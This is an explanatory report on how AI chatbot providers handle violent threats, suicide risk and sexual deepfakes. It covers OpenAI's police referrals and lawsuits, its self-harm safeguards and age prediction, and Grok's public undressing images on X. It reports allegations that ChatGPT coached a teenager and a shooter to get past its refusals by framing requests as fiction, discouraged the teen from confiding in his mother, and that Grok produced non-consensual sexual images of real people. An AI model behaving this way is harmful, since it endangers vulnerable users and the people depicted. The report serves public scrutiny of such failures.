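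A mistaken notice to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit. Parents may also know that their child is writing a horror story, or that there is a rifle in the garage. But the notices reach only parents who have linked their account to their child's, and a teenager planning an attack has good reason to avoid linking accounts or to use another one. OpenAI had not yet introduced parental controls when it banned Van Rootselaar. Some parents will ignore a notice, and some may be in danger themselves, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

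On 30 October, OpenAI announced further limits on ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give fewer details about past mass attacks, including the weapons and how the attackers got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs. OpenAI is working to apply the stricter limits on weapons information to anyone it believes is under 18, even without such signs. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation with someone who fixates on hurting another person.

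The rule on past attacks will inconvenience historians and journalists, though they can find the same facts elsewhere online. A future attacker can find them there too, but he can't discuss them for hours with a search engine or have it compare his plans with them. Ending the chat is harder to assess. It stops ChatGPT from encouraging the user, but also from suggesting that the user get help, and the user may start a new chat.

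A little evidence suggests that changes to the model affected Van Rootselaar. Her use of ChatGPT fell sharply in late 2025, after OpenAI added safeguards and began to retire GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. OpenAI says she complained about the newer updates after a series of more cautious replies. The company presents this as proof that its safeguards were working, and they may well have made ChatGPT less attractive to her. But they did not stop the attack, and by then she may have been getting encouragement elsewhere.

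### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. The quarter's total is about one referral for every six million weekly ChatGPT users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest.

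Police can also ask OpenAI for data, but they rarely make emergency requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026 and 10 in the previous half-year. OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of those 10. If the third quarter was typical, the company now volunteers warnings to the authorities much more often than they send it emergency requests.

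OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

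His arrest must therefore have come in June, before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies would help to show whether he was using ChatGPT to write a story or ChatGPT was encouraging him. The published facts don't settle whether the arrest prevented a murder or put a man in jail over a fantasy.

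OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of referrals by country, the share in which police found a weapon or other evidence of a plan, and the number of violence bans that did not lead to a referral. The last of these matters most for a case like Tumbler Ridge. If OpenAI also counted how many of the people it banned but did not refer later came to the attention of the police, it would have some idea of whether its threshold for referral was still too high.

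### The duty to warn in court

The province's first claim rests on a California case about a psychotherapist. In 1969, a patient at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go. About two months later, the patient killed Tarasoff, whose family had not been warned and who had not been warned herself. In 1976, the state's supreme court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

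*B.C. sues OpenAI* (P. K. Sharma, 2026), a detailed reading of the complaint, notes that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. In an early December motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI argues that it has no such duty, which it says belongs to a therapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person".

One objection to comparing OpenAI with a therapist is that the company never agreed to treat Van Rootselaar. Another is that a therapist meets patients regularly and is trained to judge what they say. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI knew far more about her than a social network usually knows about a user, including her diagnoses and drug use, and that it employed threat specialists who did assess her.

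The other objection is that there was no identifiable victim. This matters a great deal if the duty is to warn the victim, because OpenAI could not realistically have warned everyone in Tumbler Ridge, but less if the duty is to tell the police, who mainly need to know who is making the threat. The province has framed its claim as a failure to warn law enforcement. That framing makes good sense as a matter of safety, but a court may still decide that California law imposes no duty to warn the police.

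Some of the province's other seven claims depend less on the comparison with therapists. In one, the province alleges that OpenAI negligently supplied ChatGPT again to a person it had banned for violent misuse. In another, it alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and report threats and then did so carelessly. In the design claim, it alleges that ChatGPT was a defective product because it encouraged users and did not refuse reliably. The released logs support the design claim most because they contain what ChatGPT wrote, including after the ban.

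British Columbia's claims copy those in an earlier suit by a family, heading for heading. The province passed special laws to support its suits against tobacco and opioid companies, but it has no such law for AI and relies on ordinary California law in this suit. OpenAI argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, replied that the decision not to report was made in the United States.

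She also wrote to Canadian federal ministers to propose changes to the Criminal Code that would allow a person to be held responsible for what an AI system does. That could make executives more careful, but criminal penalties after a disaster would not alone settle which conversations reviewers should report. A reporting law would have to define when a report is required, specify which police force receives it, and protect people who report in good faith. Florida has instead sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation into the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

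No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled on 3 December that OpenAI could not keep all the chat logs secret, and allowed it to redact only narrow categories of material, such as advice on weapons and explosives. The court is due to hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

### Whether providers should report more

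The argument for reporting more is that an attack on a school is so terrible that preventing even a few would justify many mistaken reports. Police can also talk to the family or check who owns a gun, which a provider cannot do. And a provider may be the only one to hear about a plan, because people tell an assistant things they would not tell a neighbour.

But attacks are rare, so most people who write alarming things will never hurt anyone. Suppose that 1 in 500 of the users who alarm OpenAI's reviewers would go on to attack someone, and that reporting them to the police would prevent half of those attacks. The police would then get 1,000 reports for each attack they prevented, and 998 of those would be about people who were never going to attack anyone.

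Whether so many needless reports are acceptable depends mostly on what the police do. If they make a phone call and check a gun register, preventing a massacre justifies 998 needless checks. If one report in a hundred led to a harmless person being held in a cell or a psychiatric ward, about ten people would be detained for each attack prevented. Many people would still accept this to prevent a school shooting, but fewer would accept it to prevent a fist fight. OpenAI has no control over how officers respond, and the same report could bring a social worker in one country and an armed raid in another.

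Privacy is a separate objection that applies even when the police behave well. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, argues that ChatGPT conversations are company records that OpenAI can disclose at its discretion. OpenAI had tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed by citing the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts providers from disclosing users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, as CP24 reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If other courts agree, a confession to ChatGPT may have less legal protection than the same confession emailed to a friend.

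People who know that a reviewer may call the police could also stop confiding in ChatGPT. Someone with violent thoughts might then never see a suggestion to get help, or might move to an open model that no company monitors. Van Rootselaar did ask about avoiding detection after her ban, and kept going, but this is a single case and involved a ban rather than a police report. Californian therapists have worked under the *Tarasoff* rule for fifty years and still have patients, so a narrow exception to confidentiality need not destroy trust. But therapists can explain the exception at the first appointment, and few ChatGPT users are likely to have read OpenAI's policy.

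The best compromise is probably a threshold that no longer requires a threat to be imminent but still requires real evidence of intent. Van Rootselaar's stated wish to carry out a shooting, repeated over months along with her age and town, would probably meet it, though a single violent story would not. Where the evidence is weaker, notifying a parent or warning the user would be a better first step than contacting the police.

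Legal liability may push companies away from any such compromise. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데* (정, 2026), a column by a Korean lawyer, warns that a provider that searches for dangerous conversations may face more liability than one that never looks. Once its staff have read a threat, a court can ask why they did nothing. The claim that OpenAI carelessly carried out its promise to detect threats, for example, could not be made against a company that had made no such promise.

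A provider that stopped looking for threats could still face the claim that its product was defective, and a court might decide that it should have known what its users were doing. But if courts treat knowledge as the main source of liability, they will give every provider a reason to review less. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring all large providers to look for threats, and by protecting from liability those that assess threats carefully and still get one wrong.

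정 adds that Korean companies have no general legal duty to report a planned violent crime, but could be accused of negligence if they stay silent. If they do report it, they may have to prove that the danger was urgent enough to justify disclosing personal data. 정 advises companies to settle in advance who decides and on what criteria, and to keep a record that nobody can alter. With such a record from June 2025, the court in California could establish fairly quickly whether OpenAI's investigators asked for a report and who turned them down.

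## Suicide, self-harm and minors: ChatGPT's safeguards

When a ChatGPT user writes about suicide, the person in danger is usually the user, so the sanctions that work against scammers make little sense. Closing the account, which would protect a scammer's targets, protects nobody here and may remove the only place where the user has put the thought into words. A bare refusal can also do harm if someone describes how they feel for the first time and receives only a notice about the usage policy.

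When a user asks about methods of suicide or self-harm, the provider should withhold them but still respond to the user's distress. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help. Classifiers block replies that break these rules, with stricter protection for minors and people who are not logged in. At the time, OpenAI reported some threats against others to the police but did not report self-harm cases, because it considered these conversations uniquely private.

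### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society put the number at 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the percentage since. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) gave a new total of over 900 million weekly users but no new percentage. If the percentage has stayed the same, the 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 included about 1.8 million such people.

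To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of suicidal thinking, asked outside clinicians to check its definitions, and used software to search real conversations for those signs. It called the result an initial analysis that might change significantly. It also found explicit or implicit signs in 0.05% of messages. That definition is broader than the one for users, which excludes people who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

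Because the estimated share of users is so small, small detection errors can change it a lot. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000 would produce a figure of 0.1% from false positives alone, two-thirds of the published estimate. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI acknowledges some false positives but gives no error rates, so the true number could be well above or below 1.2 million.

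Even so, these users are much easier to find than the one-in-100,000 dangers in the example at the start. A classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of about 59% for these users, compared with 0.9% in that example. Deciding how to respond is harder, because the great majority of the people flagged will survive the week whatever the provider does, and the software can't reliably identify the few who won't.

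### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg et al., 2025) says that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it within months. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods, discouraged him from opening up to his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note.

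According to the complaint, ChatGPT also showed him how to get around its safeguards by offering to help if his questions were for a story. When it next answered with crisis resources, he said he was building a character, and it gave him the information. Van Rootselaar received similar advice about presenting violent requests as fiction.

The complaint also says that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16.

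A single message with a score above 90% might be a song lyric or a question about *Hamlet*, but 23 from a 16-year-old's account, with the weekly number rising, are very unlikely to have an innocent explanation. If the family's figures are right, OpenAI's software detected the danger months before he died, but the company had no procedure for using the scores to get him help from a person.

The software failed on the last photograph he sent, scoring it 0% for self-harm risk. His earlier messages made the photograph's meaning clear, but a classifier that scores a picture by itself can easily miss that.

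Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm. The comparison shows that OpenAI could have intervened, but not that cutting the teen off would have been right, since he might have been left with nobody to talk to at four in the morning.

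In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the suit, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Claims Journal (2025). Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that he said people had ignored his requests for help. They also argued that he had broken the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

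The 100 referrals do not contradict the complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT often suggested help and then continued the conversation. His earlier suicidal thoughts matter legally to what caused his death, but they are a poor defence of the safeguards, which exist for people with such thoughts. The argument about the terms of use is weaker still, because suicidal teenagers who want information will predictably lie to get it, and a safeguard that works only on those who follow the rules won't protect many of them.

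OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quotes the chats selectively. Outsiders can't yet check this against the full transcripts because OpenAI filed them under seal. By December 2025, the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed.

The case is now coordinated with similar suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California (2026) considered combining them at a hearing on 30 January. The proceeding included 33 cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

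A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. The families say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to build emotional intimacy at the expense of safety, and that this is a product defect.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The states also say that some guardrails are easy to get round, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to find out who was a child.

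### Why long conversations are dangerous

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer.

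It did not explain why. A likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages in the same intimate tone, the conversation is a strong example of how to reply, and it may influence the next reply more than training that consisted mostly of shorter exchanges.

Longer conversations would carry more risk even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a user sent 377 messages that needed a safe reply, and ChatGPT gave one 99.5% of the time. The chance of at least one unsafe reply would be 1 − 0.995³⁷⁷, or about 85%. At 99.9%, it would still be about 31%. The people who talk to ChatGPT the longest about suicide therefore run the greatest risk of an unsafe reply, and they may well be the ones in the worst state. According to the Raine complaint, Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025.

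OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies that should have been blocked. It said it was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold will flag more nurses, songwriters and bereaved relatives who write about suicide but are not at risk themselves. This matters little if they only see a hotline number they can ignore, but alerting a parent needs much stronger evidence.

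### From better replies to a human contact

OpenAI's first remedy, in September 2025, was to start sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company said these models apply safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI was looking for the model that handled distress best, whereas Anthropic's fallback on Fable 5 passes risky requests to a model with less knowledge.

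By October, OpenAI was also taking response speed into account. Its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says that when someone was using a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, the router sent the parts of the conversation that showed distress to GPT-5 Instant, which replies more quickly. Routing works only if the software detects the distress.

OpenAI also retrained the default model that month with help from more than 170 clinicians. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated the model's replies. The model is supposed to recognise indirect signs of suicidal thinking, calm the conversation and encourage contact with other people.

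ChatGPT also refers users to crisis services: the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain, and the directory findahelpline.com in most other places. These referrals are easy to provide and rarely do harm. But if Raine received more than 100 suggestions to seek help, another would probably have made little difference.

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed a gap that routing and retraining had left. A question can look harmless when the warning sign was in an earlier chat. For example, someone might say on Monday that they can't see a reason to go on, then ask about medicines in a new chat on Thursday.

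OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. If a later conversation raises a serious concern, ChatGPT can use the note to withhold details, calm the user or suggest a safer alternative. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time, but does not say how long. It also says it does not use them to personalise ordinary chats.

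A summary can also be wrong. For example, a novelist who worked on a suicidal character might get unusually guarded answers days later. OpenAI ran more than 4,000 evaluations of the summaries, which scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. In its tests on everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without summaries.

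All of these measures leave the user alone with ChatGPT. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI also introduced in May 2026, can bring in another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
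3. Trained reviewers look at the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. It contains no quotations from the chat.

The second step is sensible because it lets the user make the call first. The third greatly reduces false alarms but takes time that some people don't have. It is practical only because few conversations will need it. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of 1.8 million cases a week, OpenAI would need about 900 of them on duty at all times. If 1% of those users had a trusted contact, it would need about nine reviewers.

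The main weakness is that users have to name a contact before a crisis. Those with nobody they trust cannot do this, and many others won't think of it. OpenAI has not said how many users have named a contact, how many alerts it has sent or how often recipients thought the alerts were justified. It could measure the last of these by asking each recipient a week after the alert.

### Measured effects

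Nearly all the published evidence on these remedies comes from OpenAI. The table gives its results for suicide and self-harm.

| Change | What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 model | Recent ChatGPT traffic | 65% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines |
| October 2025 model | 630 replies in hard cases, rated by clinicians | 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
| October 2025 model | Over 1,000 hard conversations, graded by software | 91% met the guidelines, up from 77% |
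| May 2026 update | Long single conversations | Safe replies improved by 50% |
| May 2026 update | Risk spread over several conversations | Safe replies improved by 39% |

The third result is the most informative because it includes the starting rate. Failures fell from 23% to 9% of a set that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult, so neither rate describes ordinary use. The other results give only relative changes, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. That difference matters a great deal when over a million people are affected each week.

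OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a new set of hard examples. In May 2026 it reported a further 50% improvement in long conversations. A score of 95% can't rise by 50% on the same measure, so the May tests must have been harder or counted something different. Either way, the October figure made the problem OpenAI had admitted in August 2025 look closer to solved than it was.

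The clinicians' ratings provide some check on OpenAI's software, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. They agreed with one another about 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the remaining error comes from disagreement about what a good reply is.

The one prominent independent test predates all of these changes. Fortune (2025) reported on the study, by the research organisation RAND with funding from the US National Institute of Mental Health. The researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide, had clinicians rate the risk of answering each, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions. They were much less consistent on medium-risk questions, and Gemini often declined even low-risk ones, such as requests for statistics. The researchers concluded that all three needed "further refinement".

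RAND's design works well for testing whether a chatbot sets sensible limits on what it will answer. But it used single questions, so it could not detect the failure in long conversations that OpenAI admitted on the day the study came out. For a better test, outside clinicians could run several hundred long simulated conversations, some spread over several chats, and publish the share that ended in a dangerous answer. This would not put anyone at risk.

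One of the newer lawsuits suggests that the October 2025 changes were not enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that he asked ChatGPT in March whether he should kill himself, and that ChatGPT romanticised death through stories about ancient philosophers and later helped him schedule posts to appear after he died. This is one side's account of one case, so it is little evidence of how often ChatGPT fails. But it concerns explicit statements, which should be the easiest kind to recognise.

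### Guessing who is a child

Raine told ChatGPT his age, but many teenagers don't, or lie about it when they sign up. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which accounts belong to minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals its model uses, including the age a user gives, how long the account has existed and the times of day when it is active. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about.

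If the model estimates that a user is under 18, or OpenAI is unsure, the account gets the version for minors, now called ChatGPT for Teens. This version reduces content such as gore, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play and the promotion of extreme dieting. OpenAI's January list of such content also included depictions of self-harm.

The age prediction can change, so an adult who has used the full version for months may have their account restricted. To undo this, the adult sends a live selfie, an identity document or both to Persona, which also checks identities for Anthropic. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

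OpenAI doesn't publish how often its system mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors. The only figure for the first error comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases. The Journal also put the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, according to The Decoder, so that rate would give about 12 million children the adult version. But 12% was the error rate "at one point", according to Briefly's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, and the system may have improved since.

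There is no comparable figure for adults placed in the teen version, but there could be many, because adults far outnumber children. If 1.1 billion adults used ChatGPT each week and the system misjudged 5% of them, 55 million would be in the teen version. They would make up about 38% of its users, and the 88 million correctly identified minors would make up the rest.

OpenAI's choice to apply teen restrictions when it is unsure of a user's age is reasonable for most of the content on its list. An adult who can't generate a gory story for a day loses little, and those willing to send a selfie can use it to verify their age. The choice is less reasonable if the teen version gives less detailed answers about subjects an adult urgently needs to discuss, such as an eating disorder or abuse.

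Age prediction would probably not have saved Raine, because ChatGPT already had his age. The Habib case also concerns what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to a boy who asked it directly about suicide. No adult should have received those replies either, so for self-harm, the quality of the safeguards that apply to all users matters more than sorting users by age.

### Parental controls, alerts and privacy

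OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. A parent can link their account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the software and trained reviewers find signs of serious self-harm. Parents can't read the conversations. OpenAI says an alert contains only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager, so it may involve the authorities when a minor is at risk, despite its general reluctance to do so in self-harm cases.

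In February 2026, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no numbers. As with the notices about violence bans, the teenagers who most need an alert may refuse to link accounts. Still, Raine's case partly supports the feature. According to the complaint, he told ChatGPT that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, and his parents learned what he had written only after his death.

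Alerting a parent can also put a teenager in danger. Some teenagers are suicidal because of what a parent does to them, or because they fear how their family would react to their sexuality or a pregnancy. An alert that mentions only self-harm keeps the reason private, but it can still lead to an interrogation, a confiscated phone or a beating. If the teenager has mentioned that the parent is the problem, reviewers who read the conversation might notice and hold the alert back.

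Requiring the teenager's agreement doesn't fully solve this, because a controlling parent can insist. Letting the teenager choose another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would protect them better. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring trusted contacts for teenagers, with parental oversight, but the version it launched in May 2026 is only for adults. Even if OpenAI extends the feature to teenagers, those with violent parents might still have no safe person to name, depending on how much the parents oversee.

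The other main objection is surveillance. As with violent thoughts, some people will stop confiding in ChatGPT, or disguise what they mean, if they learn that a stranger may read their messages. A safety summary is also a company's written record of someone's worst moments, and a court could order its release, as one did with Van Rootselaar's chat logs.

OpenAI can reply that adults choose whether to have a trusted contact, that the contact never sees the chat, and that the summaries are narrow and temporary. These limits reduce the harm from sharing information, but they don't make the scanning optional. OpenAI was already scoring messages when Raine was alive, and if the complaint is right, that monitoring reduced his privacy and gave him almost no protection. Stopping the scans would restore some privacy, but OpenAI would then miss people like him. A well-designed alert at least gives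 users some benefit from being monitored.

For adults, that makes a strong case for alerts that the user sets up in advance, but it doesn't justify alerting relatives or the police without consent whenever a score is high. With a precision of 59%, about four in ten of those alerts would be mistakes, and many of the rest would expose people who were in distress but in no immediate danger.

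## Sexual images and child abuse material: Grok and the reporting system

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image or video, usually supplies a photograph of a person who has no part in the conversation and may never find out. On the social network X, many women found out quickly because the chatbot Grok posted the pictures publicly.

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X. Grok has its own account on X, and in late 2025 users could ask it to alter other people's photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a picture of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat, just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day, she saw from her notifications that users were asking Grok to undress her down to a bikini.

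### How many images Grok posted

xAI had given Grok a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. Requests to undress people picked up in late December. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest exploded. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

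Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of them, one to identify images of women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, classified a random sample of 20,000 with the help of AI. Bouchaud (2026) analysed another 20,000 from slightly earlier in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics.

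| Estimate by | Dates of images | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The first share amounts to 1.8 million of all the images Grok posted, and the second to about 3 million. The CCDH has a history of conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech and had the suit dismissed by a court. But a newspaper using a different method also estimated well over a million, which gives the CCDH's work some support.

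These figures don't measure how many images were made without consent. The CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself, and nobody could check whether each person had agreed or even existed. But the estimates also leave out everything users made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

The figure for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates this as "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. The number is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and a picture of a child in swimwear may not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

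For comparison, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for such material, identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Most of the Grok pictures of children therefore probably either fell outside the legal definition or never reached the charity's analysts.

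### X's restrictions

X first responded by threatening users. In early January, a spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Grok posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to write the apology. xAI had been silent for days.

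Around 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and so could non-subscribers, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). Futurism noted that the web version still produced graphic images for free. Charging makes users easier to identify, since most will leave payment details, but it also means X earns money from the abuse.

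On 14 January, X went further and said it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's separate app or website, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app was still undressing real people after the change.

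### What failed

X's written policy covered the worst of the images, so it was not the main failure. X claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The policy was less clear about images of adults in bikinis until X added a rule on them in mid-January, but a rule against undressing strangers is easy to write.

A classifier could have handled this problem. Many users asked Grok in plain words to remove someone's clothes. Harmful images were also common. If 41% of images are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 93% of its flags are correct. X's filter blocked most bikini requests within about two weeks of Musk's post, so xAI could presumably have built one before launch.

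xAI chose to launch a tool that let any user edit any stranger's photograph and published the result automatically. Vicens and Satter report that one expert had warned that it was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised". According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM on X a "low risk item".

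A simple design change, letting Grok edit only photographs from the requester's own account, would have prevented much of the abuse. Nobody could then have undressed the musician in Rio by replying to her post. Users could still have uploaded her picture again themselves, but that would have taken an extra step, and she would not have received the notifications.

xAI may also have had little reason to hurry. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde article that Vergnolle links to. That is only a suspicion, and a badly understaffed company could have made the same mistakes without any such plan. Plaintiffs in lawsuits have made further allegations, including that xAI trained Grok on CSAM,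 which no court has yet accepted.

### What public posting added

Programs that undress people in photographs existed long before Grok. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. That figure is not directly comparable to counts of Grok's images, because a video takes more work than an edited photograph. Grok's users also needed no special forum or technical skill.

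Grok's account posted the pictures it made on a network where the victim and her friends, colleagues and classmates might see them, whereas a private tool leaves the user to decide whether to share them. Other users could also learn what to type from each public request. Victims could not stop the abuse by reporting one post, because anyone could ask for another picture. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" to Grok, as if it were the person responsible.

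Researchers could count the abusive images because they were public on X, but nobody outside xAI can count what people make in the private app. X restricted only the public account, which ended the part of the problem that journalists could measure. The private images may be less harmful on average, since some never leave the user's phone, but a user can still post them elsewhere or send them to a victim's school.

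### What regulators have done

Within days, governments including those of Britain, France, India, Australia and Brazil began investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok.

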